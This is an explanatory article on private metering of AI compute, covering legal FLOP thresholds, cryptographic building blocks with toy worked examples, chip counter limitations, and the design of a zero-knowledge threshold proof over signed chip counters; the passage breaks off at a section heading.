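# Private Metering of AI Compute: Zero-Knowledge Proofs, Secure Aggregation and Coarse Reporting

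## Compute limits, private usage logs and the cryptography that connects them

Private metering of AI compute is a family of proposed techniques that would let an operator, the company or state running a stock of AI chips, show that the chips did no more than an agreed amount of work without handing over its usage logs. The verifier, who checks that the operator kept to the limit, could be a regulator, treaty partner or auditor. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Most of the tools were developed before anyone needed to meter AI chips, and engineers have tried related ones on smart electricity meters and at cryptocurrency exchanges. As far as public sources show, nobody has yet used a complete system of this kind on AI chips.

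### Why laws count operations

A large AI model gets its abilities from training, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months. More computation has tended to produce more capable models. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade. Computation also leaves traces that data and algorithms do not. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists the usual reasons for regulating it: outsiders can detect training because it needs buildings and a great deal of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted.

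The count is still a rough proxy. Ansari notes that the compute behind frontier systems has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. A developer can also stay under the threshold by training a small model on a larger one's outputs, or by using extra compute when the model answers instead of during training.

The European Union set the lower of the two compute thresholds now in use. Under the current text of *Article 51* on the AI Act Service Desk, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The model is then classified as posing systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

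In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted the same threshold. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, also counts operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, and is the only one of the three state laws in force. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act originally had a cost test for models as well, but the legislature dropped it in favour of California's approach, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)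 explains. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, also uses 10²⁶, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and ten thousand such chips would take just under four months.

None of these laws gives the regulator a way to measure compute directly. Ansari compared the European, American and British arrangements and found that all of them relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to check those figures or detect a run that a developer left out. Illinois goes furthest. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that large developers must pay for a yearly independent audit from 2028. The audit covers compliance with the act and the company's internal controls, but the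 summary mentions no measurement taken from the chips. In California, the Department of Technology must consider, when it reviews the law's definitions each year, whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

Treaty proposals depend even more on verification. Ansari surveys several, including an international AI agency modeled on the nuclear inspectorate and a "Global Compute Pause Button" with FLOP caps and chip registries. All of them need metering and private verification that no one has yet built to the standard a treaty would require. In 2026, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" where they might one day discuss compute limits (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, the US Treasury secretary named model testing, human control and a channel for incident alerts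 as topics, but did not mention compute limits, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Why neither the logs nor a declaration will do

The simplest check would be for the operator to hand over its logs of which chips ran, for how long, how they were connected and how much power they drew. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, across ten model architectures, from signals such as power draw, network traffic and processor use. A competitor or foreign ministry with the same logs could presumably use this method to see when a large run began and roughly how big it was. O'Gara and colleagues raise related concerns about trade secrets and state surveillance. Within one country, a cloud provider may serve as a trusted intermediary, but Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options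 for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that the parties to an international agreement may have no one they would all trust with such a detailed view of their AI programmes.

An operator that simply declares its compute to be "below 10²⁶" discloses almost nothing, but the declaration may be false. Penalties deter false declarations only if someone detects them, and the fines are small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars a frontier developer spends. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

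Cryptography lets an operator keep its usage logs private while publishing a short claim about its compute use, with evidence that an outsider can check.

### From a chip's counter to a published figure

Suppose one chip runs for 112 of the 168 hours in a week at 10¹⁵ operations a second, for a total of about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A usage counter that can only increase records this work inside the chip. At the end of the week, the chip uses a key that never leaves the hardware to sign a record of the counter reading, the chip's identity and the time.

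The operator collects such records from every chip in the chip registry, the agreed list of chips whose usage must be accounted for. A single operator can then prove a threshold statement about its own records, for example that the registered chips did at most 5 × 10²⁴ operations that week. Alternatively, several operators can compute a joint total that none of them could work out from its own records. In both cases the verifier receives a published report and some means of checking it, and the 112 hours remain private. The claim needs careful wording because the laws above count operations per model, while a chip's counter records work of every kind.

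### The building blocks

A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The chip keeps the private key, and the registry lists the matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, a long-established signature scheme, the public key is the pair 187 and 3, and the private key is 107. To sign its reading of 112, the chip raises 112 to the 107th power, divides by 187 and keeps the remainder, 139, as the signature. The verifier cubes 139, divides by 187 and gets the remainder 112, which matches the reading. If the operator had changed the reading to 90, the check would have failed. Numbers this small provide no security, because anyone can factor 187 into 11 and 17 and work out the private key. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long.

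A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns "busy hours: 112" and "busy hours: 113" into 64-character strings with no visible resemblance.

The operator can use a hash to make a commitment, a short value that fixes a hidden number so that nobody can change it later. The operator attaches a long random string to the reading and publishes the hash of both together. Without the string, the verifier could discover a reading of 112 by hashing every whole number from 0 to 168 and seeing which one matched. The verifier cannot guess the string, and the operator cannot find a different reading that fits the published value.

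Some commitments also allow arithmetic. In a common form, the commitment to a reading v is gᵛ × hʳ, where g and h are public numbers, r is random, and all results are remainders after division by a large prime. Multiplying the commitments to two readings gives a commitment to their sum, without opening either one.

A Merkle tree lets an operator commit to many records by publishing one hash. For four records with hashes H1 to H4, the operator hashes H1 and H2 together into H12, H3 and H4 into H34, and then H12 and H34 into a single root, which it publishes. To show later that the third record was included, it hands over that record with H4 and H12, and the verifier recomputes the root and checks that it matches the published one. This proof takes two extra hashes for four records and twenty for a million. It shows that a record is in the set but not that the set is complete, so the verifier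 checks completeness against the chip registry.

The central tool is the zero-knowledge proof. Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing Proofs*, describe a prover and a verifier who agree on a property with some public inputs and some private ones, the latter known as the witness. Cryptographers ask three things of the proof:

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and the prover has the witness, the verifier accepts.
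- *Soundness*: a prover without a valid witness cannot make the verifier accept, except with negligible probability.
- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns nothing about the witness beyond the fact that it satisfies the statement.

Schnorr's protocol is one of the simplest such proofs. In this small example, each power of 2 is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The prover's secret is 7, and its public value is 2⁷, which leaves 13. To prove that it knows the secret, the prover picks a fresh random number, say 5, computes 2⁵, and sends the remainder, 9. The verifier replies with a random challenge between 0 and 10, say 3. The prover computes 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. Because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, it can subtract 22 and send 4. The verifier then checks that 2⁴ and 9 × 13³ leave the same remainder after division by 23. Both leave 16, so it accepts the proof.

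An honest prover always passes, since both sides equal 2 raised to the power 5 + 3 × 7. A prover who doesn't know the secret can prepare for only one challenge, because correct answers to two different challenges after the same opening number would reveal the secret by subtraction. Its chance of passing is therefore 1 in 11 here, and negligible with numbers of realistic size. Someone without the secret could also forge a transcript that looks the same by choosing the challenge and answer first and then calculating the opening number, so the transcript reveals nothing about the secret beyond what is already public. If the prover derives the challenge from a hash of the public values and the opening number, it can publish one proof for everyone, without a live verifier.

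A proof about compute works the same way but has to prove a much larger statement, which is that the operator knows a correctly signed record for every chip in the registry, that the records match the published root, and that their readings add up to no more than the limit. General proof systems can express this, though Russinovich and colleagues estimate that the prover does several orders of magnitude more work than the plain computation takes.

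The other approach, computing a joint total, uses secret sharing. For example, if three operators used 30, 50 and 20 units of compute, each splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to that number, ignoring the thousands, and gives one share to each of three share-holders.

| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 | Adds up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 412 | 870 | 748 | 2030 → 30 |
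| Operator B | 105 | 333 | 612 | 1050 → 50 |
| Operator C | 901 | 77 | 42 | 1020 → 20 |
| Column total | 418 | 280 | 402 | 1100 → 100 |

Each holder publishes only its column total, and the three totals give 100. A single share is a random number, so no holder can tell from its own column what any operator used. If even an exact total would reveal too much, the publisher can add calibrated random noise so that one contributor's data barely changes the result, a method called differential privacy.

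### What present chips lack

All of this cryptography depends on the signed record being accurate. If a counter was wrong when the chip signed it, the proof will still verify, but its conclusion will be unreliable.

Today's chips already record their own activity. Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre accelerator, has performance counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses and power. It also has keys fused in at manufacture and can sign reports about its own firmware. However, there is no trustworthy link between the counters and this signing system. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) found no tamper-evident usage monitoring in current commercial GPUs (the graphics processors that do most AI work), including the H100. Anyone with privileged control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress the counters.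 In a compute agreement, the operator has that control and is also the only party with a motive to misuse it.

Monfared and colleagues propose a substitute that does not use counters. A challenger sends the chip puzzles that demand heavy computation or memory use and times the answers; a chip already busy with other work responds late. They offer these timings as heuristic indicators and claim no cryptographic guarantee, and the timings do not provide a count of operations that could be summed over a year. Industry has made progress on the related problem of verifying chip location. Nvidia announced in late 2026 that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips are, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but this does not measure how the chips are used.

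Another candidate is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that runs known code and signs a report, called an attestation, of what it ran. A TEE could check the usage records and attest to the result. Russinovich and colleagues put the overhead below 10 per cent. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, which relies on mathematics, this approach relies on the hardware's resistance to attack, and attackers have broken several TEEs.

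The most developed plan for purpose-built hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and Aarne set out for the British research agency ARIA. It puts two components around an AI chip. A Guarantee Processor monitors the chip's workload and checks it against agreed rules, and a Secure Enclosure makes physical tampering evident. Developers could then make verifiable claims about their compute use without disclosing how they build their models. The design would be open source so that rival states could each search it for backdoors. FlexHEG remains a proposal, and Ansari classes on-chip metering in general as still needing research. Petrie and Aarne argued for deployment by 2027. They roughly estimate that a version built into the chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the day a manufacturer starts work, to replace unmodified chips at the frontier. Parts retrofitted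 to existing machines could arrive sooner, but an attacker might find them easier to remove.

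## What a private compliance proof should state

A zero-knowledge proof establishes only one formula about the hidden records. Suppose an operator proves that its registered chips did no more than 10²⁵ operations in January, and repeats the proof for February and March. All three proofs could be valid even if the operator spent the quarter training a single model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is three times the European threshold, which applies to a model's total training compute rather than to compute per month.

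The operator and the verifier therefore have to settle the formula before anyone builds a proof for it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that the uses an operator declares comply with the rules and checking that it left no large use undeclared. Four kinds of threshold statement cover different parts of that task.

In the formulas, cᵢ(t) is the signed counter reading of chip i at time t. U(s, t) is the work that all registered chips did between times s and t, which is the sum of cᵢ(t) − cᵢ(s) over the registry. Uⱼ is the part of that work done for declared run j. T is the agreed limit, and r is a smaller allowance for unexplained work.

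| Statement | Formula | Records needed | What a proof discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period total | U(start, end) ≤ T | Two readings per chip | One "yes" |
| Rolling total | U(s, s + W) ≤ T for every s | Frequent readings from every chip | One "yes" for all windows together |
| Run limit | Uⱼ ≤ T for every declared run j | A run label on each piece of work, and a history of which results fed into which | One "yes", and perhaps the number of runs |
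| Compute accounting | The run limit, plus U(start, end) − ΣUⱼ ≤ r | The same, plus evidence that each declared job is real | That the operator has explained all but r of its work |

### Limits on total use

If the total compute used by registered chips in a period is at most T, no single run on those chips in that period can have exceeded T, because one run cannot be larger than the sum of all runs. The operator doesn't have to define "training" or disclose what any chip was doing. But this means the total also includes harmless work, so a company that mostly uses its chips to answer customers' questions (inference) could exceed the limit without training anything.

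If the limit T applies to fixed periods, an operator could do T operations in the last week of January and another T in the first week of February, and comply in both months. A rolling total prevents this by applying the limit to every stretch of length W. If W is 30 days and there is one reading a day, any 30-day stretch lies inside a 31-day stretch that starts and ends at a reading, so proving the limit for each of those 31-day stretches is enough. For 10,000 chips, this takes about 3.65 million readings a year, compared with 20,000 for a single annual total.

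The length of the window matters too. Under a limit of T per 30 days, a 90-day run can still reach 3T. Baker and colleagues note that frontier development tends to take several months. A longer window would catch slow runs, but it would also catch more inference unless T rose too.

Other proposals limit each chip separately. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes ways to enforce a pause in AI development, acknowledges that an operator could avoid per-chip caps by splitting a large run into many smaller ones. A thousand chips that each stay within a cap of q can still do up to 1,000 × q in total.

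These statements cover only the chips in the registry, and no government has a ready-made registry. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that the US export-control bureau's licence and shipping records track cumulative shipments, so they don't show which chips are at a site today. Most buyers don't have to keep inventory logs for the bureau, though one class of approved foreign data centres does.

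A proof about registered chips would also not reveal training runs on any hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, concludes that inspectors could find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was concealing them. With active concealment, they could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 10,000 hidden chips would pass 10²⁵ operations in twelve days, and 100,000 would pass 10²⁶ in the same time.

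### Limits on each run

A run limit comes closest to existing laws. It lets an operator run as many chips as it likes, as long as no single model takes more than T, but the verifier needs to know which work belongs to which model.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how flexHEG hardware could record the work behind a result. Each Guarantee Processor would attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result, listing the operations that went into it. If chips A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations, the processors could combine their receipts into one for X + Y + Z, then replace that total with "less than L FLOP". Only this last receipt would leave the data centre. If a developer trained two branches from the same partly trained model and later merged them, the processors would have to count the shared work only once.

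Someone also has to decide which earlier work counts toward a model's total. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues for hard limits on compute, proposes some rules. A fine-tuned model carries the compute of the original model plus that of the fine-tuning and any data preparation for it. A distilled model, which learns from a larger model's outputs, carries the compute of both. If the larger model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and the smaller one 2 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which crosses the American threshold though neither run does alone. Discarded trials do not count, so a developer that trained ten models with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each and kept the best would report 9 × 10²⁵, a tenth of the compute it used.

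The operator labels its own runs, so it can mislabel them. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer that splits one large run into stages and declares them as unrelated runs. The later stages need the results of the earlier ones, which the developer could bring back in disguised as outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest logging a hash of all outside data. The verifier could later match it against a hash from an auditor who had inspected the same data and judged it to be human-generated.

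A developer could also train several models, each within the limit, and combine them after they leave the monitored hardware, for example as a mixture of experts, which sends each input to one or more specialised networks. Petrie and colleagues think recombining released models is somewhat unlikely to bring a larger gain than another tenfold increase in compute would, and they recommend setting thresholds conservatively. But to be sure of catching systems equivalent to a 10²⁶ run, a regulator might have to set the limit at 10²⁵, which would cover many more developers. Regulators could also use basic information about runs to look for large numbers of similar ones happening at the same time, but the operator would have to disclose that information.

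### Accounting for all the work

A run limit cannot catch an undeclared run, but compute accounting closes that gap for registered chips. The operator shows that each declared job complied and that the declared jobs add up to nearly everything the chips did. Any undeclared run on those chips must then fit within the remainder, r. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, state the argument in terms of time, that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Idle chips need no explanation if the hardware can verify that they were idle.

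The remainder has to stay below T over the longest run the rule is meant to catch. If an operator may leave 9 × 10²⁴ operations unexplained every month, a hidden run could use 2.7 × 10²⁵ in a quarter. Baker and colleagues warn that small violations can add up across categories, for example if an operator combines unexplained work in known data centres with work at a hidden one. They suggest a buffer, such as halving the threshold for each part of the check.

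Compute accounting requires more from operators than the other statements because they must show that the declared jobs happened, for instance by proving the training computation itself. Even then, the chips' counters may not match the declared total, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory and the counters include the repeats. If a declared run needs 10²⁵ distinct operations and the counters show 1.5 × 10²⁵, the difference could be repeated calculations or an undeclared second job.

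For verifiers who have only external sensors, Baker and colleagues give several ways to handle the mismatch. One is to count chip-hours and assume that the operator worked efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak that useful work achieves. Baker and colleagues put it at anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, and say that training commonly reaches about half. Running 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent utilisation, it will expect a declared run of 10²⁵ operations to take 5.6 million chip-hours. An honest operator that reached only 40 per cent would have used 6.9 million, and could not account for about 1.4 million of them. If the verifier assumed 40 per cent and the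 operator secretly reached 50, the operator would have about 1.4 million chip-hours to spare, enough for 2.5 × 10²⁴ hidden operations.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that a verifier who reads the power meters and checks the declared number format still can't be sure what the chips did. The verifier could reduce this uncertainty with further checks, such as re-running declared work.

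An operator can avoid explaining its workloads if it can show that its chips could not have worked together on a large training run. O'Gara and colleagues propose grouping chips into fixed pods with fast connections inside and very slow ones to the outside. A pod of 128 chips, the example Scher and Thiergart give, could do at most 3.3 × 10²³ operations in 30 days, whatever its operator declared. Scher and Thiergart consider this approach feasible with existing technology, but warn that the limits might rule out legitimate work with images or video. Better methods for training across slow connections could also weaken the guarantee.

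### A worked example

The scale of the operation determines which statement is useful. The following arithmetic is illustrative and does not come from a published assessment. It assumes chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a 30-day period, a limit of 10²⁵ operations per run, and an operator that used all its capacity.

| Registered chips | Most they could do in 30 days | Share the operator must explain to leave less than 10²⁵ |
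|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | None |
| 10,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 61% |
| 100,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 99.6% |

With 1,000 chips, a limit on the total is enough, and the chip count alone enforces it. Even at full speed, the chips cannot reach 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, so a usage proof adds nothing. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that when a rule caps how much computing power someone may own, the verifier needs to check ownership but not use. However, the chip count is enough only for a limited time, because the same 1,000 chips would pass 10²⁵ operations after 116 days at full speed.

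With 10,000 chips, a month's total of 2.6 × 10²⁵ could be a single run or three runs of 8.6 × 10²⁴ each. Only the single run breaks the rule, so the operator has to prove how it divided the work. The total alone would be enough if it were below 10²⁵, for example because the chips had been idle for most of the month.

An operator with 100,000 chips must account for 96 per cent of its work, including any military or commercially sensitive jobs. Under a fixed threshold, an operator must therefore account for a larger share of its work as its fleet grows.

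The peak rate is uncertain. Baker and colleagues' report gives only one H100 figure, 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, in a calculation of storage costs. This is about twice the rate in the table. At that rate, 1,000 chips could do 5.1 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days and would reach 10²⁵ in 58 days.

### Units

The H100 figure depends partly on what counts as an operation. *ELECTRA* (2020), a paper about a method for training language models, counts the multiplications and additions in a matrix calculation separately. Counting fused multiply-adds, in which a chip does both in one step, would give half as many, as the paper notes. A run of 6 × 10²⁴ fused steps is under a 10²⁵ limit if each step counts as one operation, but reaches 1.2 × 10²⁵ if each counts as two. *ELECTRA* also counts mathematical operations, while a chip's counter would record what the hardware executed. An agreement has to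 specify one convention, and the counters have to follow it.

Number formats cause a similar problem. Chips generally calculate faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, so an unweighted count could penalise a developer for switching to the shorter format. An agreement could instead give each format a weight, w, and limit the weighted sum:

Σ (w × operations in that format) ≤ T

If 8-bit operations had half the weight of 16-bit ones, 10²⁵ 8-bit operations would count as 5 × 10²⁴. The chip would then need a separate counter for each format, because the operator could otherwise claim that all its work was in the format with the lowest weight. If a chip records only busy hours, the verifier can't tell which formats it used and would have to multiply those hours by the highest weighted rate.

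Chip designs also differ. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) proposes a common unit based on the work each design can deliver instead of its advertised maximum. This unit suits a market in computing time, but the advertised maximum, if accurate, is safer for setting an upper limit because a chip cannot exceed it. In compute accounting, though, using the maximum makes honest operators appear to have unexplained compute, as the utilisation example showed.

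### What repeated answers give away

Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but the bits add up. Suppose an operator did 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and the verifier knows only that the figure is between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ but may choose a new limit after each answer.

| Limit tested (× 10²⁵) | Can the operator prove it stayed under? | Range left (× 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.162 | No | 3.162 to 10 |
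| 5.623 | Yes | 3.162 to 5.623 |
| 4.217 | Yes | 3.162 to 4.217 |
| 3.652 | No | 3.652 to 4.217 |
| 3.924 | Yes | 3.652 to 3.924 |
| 3.786 | Yes | 3.652 to 3.786 |
| 3.718 | Yes | 3.652 to 3.718 |
| 3.685 | No | 3.685 to 3.718 |

Eight answers narrow the figure to an interval less than 1 per cent wide. This can happen even if every proof is perfectly zero-knowledge, because that property does not limit how many statements a verifier can ask about.

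The parties can prevent this by fixing the limit, registry, period and units before the period starts, and allowing only one question per period. They also need to restrict questions about parts of the registry, because a verifier who asks about ten sites and then about nine of them could learn something about the tenth. A check on rolling totals should give one answer covering all windows, since 365 separate daily answers would show when the operator was busiest.

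Under these conditions, an answer the verifier expects reveals very little. If the verifier was already 99 per cent sure the operator would pass, the answer conveys 0.08 bits on average. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that the most protective tests should output only whether the operator complied. They warn that outputs of even a few kilobytes could leak algorithms or small amounts of data.

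For the three "no" answers in the table, the operator would probably send no proof, since it cannot prove a false statement. If it proves every true one, the verifier learns as much from a missing proof as from an explicit "no". Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal to cooperate can create a presumption of a violation, and that an agreement on AI could make refusal itself a breach.

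An operator might also fail to produce a proof because some of its chips broke and left no final reading. The agreement could count each missing chip as running at its peak rate for the missing time. In a fleet of 1,000, ten chips missing for 30 days would add 2.6 × 10²² operations, or 1 per cent of the fleet's capacity over that period. An operator well under the limit could still prove compliance, and nobody could lower a total by losing records. If the result is still unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then opening a focused investigation or, in extreme cases, ordering a temporary shutdown.

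### Declared runs between rival states

An agreement could require countries to declare large training runs without capping them. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China must declare any run above a set amount of compute in advance and allow it to be monitored. Daley presents this as a way to reduce strategic surprise when neither side wants to stop development. The statement to prove is that every run with Uⱼ > T appears on the declared list. This requires compute accounting, because the verifier has to know that no large run is missing.

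The deal exposes more than a cap would. Each declaration reveals to the rival that a large run is coming. To check that smaller runs stayed below the threshold, a monitor might want chip inventories, network layouts and utilisation figures. Daley notes that these could show how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work. Even a series of aggregate reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, hiring records and power data. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better tools.

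Daley's main argument is that fear of spying and doubt about compliance make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. He compares this with the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept rather than a technical calculation.

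The allowance r in compute accounting is a number of the same kind. For 100,000 chips over 30 days, an allowance of 5 × 10²⁴ would require the operator to explain 98 per cent of its capacity. An allowance of 2 × 10²⁵ would lower that to 92 per cent but leave room for a hidden run of twice the European threshold. Cryptography can reduce how much each explanation reveals, but it does not determine what r should be.

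Daley proposes that monitoring channels be "filterable", meaning that the inspected state can check what data the channels collected, kept and disclosed. He considers it unproven that this can be done against a hostile state. He also wants evidence during training, because proof that arrives only after a model is finished gives the other side information but no warning. But more frequent proofs would show more about the laboratory's schedule.

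### Why a correct proof may still miss the policy aim

Baker and colleagues stress that even a reliable proof that a model took fewer than X operations would not show whether the rule reduced the risk it was meant to address. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations, so a compliant run could eventually produce the kind of model the threshold was meant to prevent. A limit on each training run would also miss the extra compute a model uses when it answers, while a total over a set period would count it.

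A paper from NIPP, an American defence-policy institute, rejects the approach entirely, calling it a category error to treat AI like a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that states compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a strong argument against expecting a compute cap to work like a limit on missiles, since the same data centre can serve both a hospital and an army. It is a weaker argument against counting compute, which is one of the inputs the paper lists. Daley proposes a declaration scheme, which is less demanding than a cap, but he accepts that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

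Baker and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds and periodic review. Regularly changing the threshold would bring back the leak that a fixed threshold prevents, because testing old records against a new threshold reveals more about the same hidden figure. A regulator can avoid this by applying each new threshold only to later periods.

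## How a zero-knowledge threshold proof over signed chip counters works

The simplest threshold statement is about the total for a period. An operator can prove it from counter readings that its chips have signed, without showing the verifier any of the readings.

A limited literature search found no published system that does this for AI chips. The design described here combines parts that researchers have built or proposed separately. The closest published work, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026), counts the operations in declared training steps instead of reading the chips' counters.

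### Why the chip has to sign

A counter reading is a fact about the outside world, and no calculation on the operator's files can show that it is correct. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies proofs that depend on such facts. A prover claims that secret data passes a test that involves questioning an outside source, such as a laboratory or a physician. The paper shows that in general no zero-knowledge proof of such a claim exists, even if the prover and verifier can compute for much longer than the test takes.

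Their argument uses a table of random zeros and ones, with one row for each possible secret. Anyone who names a row can look up its entries. The prover claims to know a row of all zeros. A dishonest prover could pick any row, pretend that its entries are all zero and otherwise follow the rules. Its messages would look exactly like an honest prover's, so the verifier could catch it only by looking up that row. The verifier can't do this because the choice of row is the secret, so it doesn't know which one to look up.

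Signatures remove this obstacle. If the source signs each answer together with the question, the prover can show that the signatures are valid without revealing the signed answers. Chiesa and colleagues show that every test of this kind then has a zero-knowledge proof that the verifier can check quickly. Their result assumes only a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. The verifier has to trust the signer, which in compute metering is the chip, to sign only genuine answers and to keep its key secret.

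### The signed record

A usable record needs five fields.

| Field | Content | What the operator could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | A number that matches one entry in the registry | Pass off an idle chip's record as a busy chip's |
| Interval | The reading time the record belongs to, such as "end of January" | Use one record for two reading times |
| Cumulative reading | Everything the counter has recorded so far | Leave out work done between two records |
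| Freshness value | A random number that the verifier publishes at the reading time | Submit an old record with a lower reading |
| Signature | Covers the other four fields, made with a key inside the chip | Change any of them |

The reading should be a lifetime total. O'Gara and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant monotonic counters, which can only increase, for any total that has to survive a reboot, such as the number of operations a chip has ever performed. Manufacturers built the performance counters on current chips for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest way to meter compute on the chip, but also the weakest against a determined opponent.

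A cruder counter might be available sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a firmware change that would make chips stop once they had used up a licensed allowance. It measures usage in clock cycles because all AI chips can count them, and because a chip probably has several clocks that engineers could compare to detect tampering. A cycle count does not show how much work the chip did in each cycle, so a threshold proof would have to multiply the count by the maximum number of operations the chip can do per cycle. This multiplier is about 670,000 for a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second and has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The registry would list it as the chip's weight wᵢ, next to its public key. An idle chip whose clock kept running would therefore count as working at full speed.

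The freshness value prevents replays using a common technique. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), security circuits on a chip generate a random number, called a nonce, and accept a usage licence only if the regulator has signed it for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. For a usage record, the verifier chooses the number instead and the chip signs it.

A freshness value shows only that the chip signed the record after the verifier published the value. This prevents an operator from using an older, lower reading as the closing one, but the operator could still sign the opening reading late, which would leave earlier work out of the total. If it ran its chips for the first ten days of January before signing the opening readings, those ten days would go uncounted. The operator therefore has to publish a commitment to its records, such as a Merkle root, soon after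 each freshness value appears, perhaps within an hour. If the same record closes January and opens February, there is no gap between the two periods.

### The inputs and the five checks

The verifier sees the public inputs. These are the registry root, which fixes every chip's identity, key and weight; the period and its two freshness values; the Merkle roots of the opening and closing records; and the limit T. The private inputs are the records, their signatures and the random strings that hide the records inside the Merkle trees. The operator proves that it knows private inputs that pass five checks:

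1. *Signatures.* Each record belongs to a published Merkle root, has the right interval and freshness value, and carries a valid signature under the key in its registry entry.
2. *Coverage.* Every registry entry has exactly one record for each required reading time.
3. *No falling counters.* For every chip, cᵢ(end) − cᵢ(start) ≥ 0.
4. *Total.* S = Σ wᵢ × (cᵢ(end) − cᵢ(start)).
5. *Limit.* T − S ≥ 0.

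The coverage check stops the operator from leaving out its busiest chips. It can do this by giving each registry entry its own slot in the circuit, the system of equations that expresses the checks, and requiring valid records in every slot. The circuit then rebuilds the whole registry tree from the slots and compares the result with the public root. If the operator had skipped an entry, the roots would differ. For 10,000 chips, rebuilding the tree takes 9,999 hashes to join the branches. Checking each chip's membership separately would take 14 hashes per chip, or 140,000, and would also need a check that no chip is counted twice.

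A chip may break before it signs a closing record. If the agreement counts missing chips at their peak rate, the circuit can accept the chip's last signed reading plus that rate multiplied by the time since that reading.

### Why the proof needs range checks

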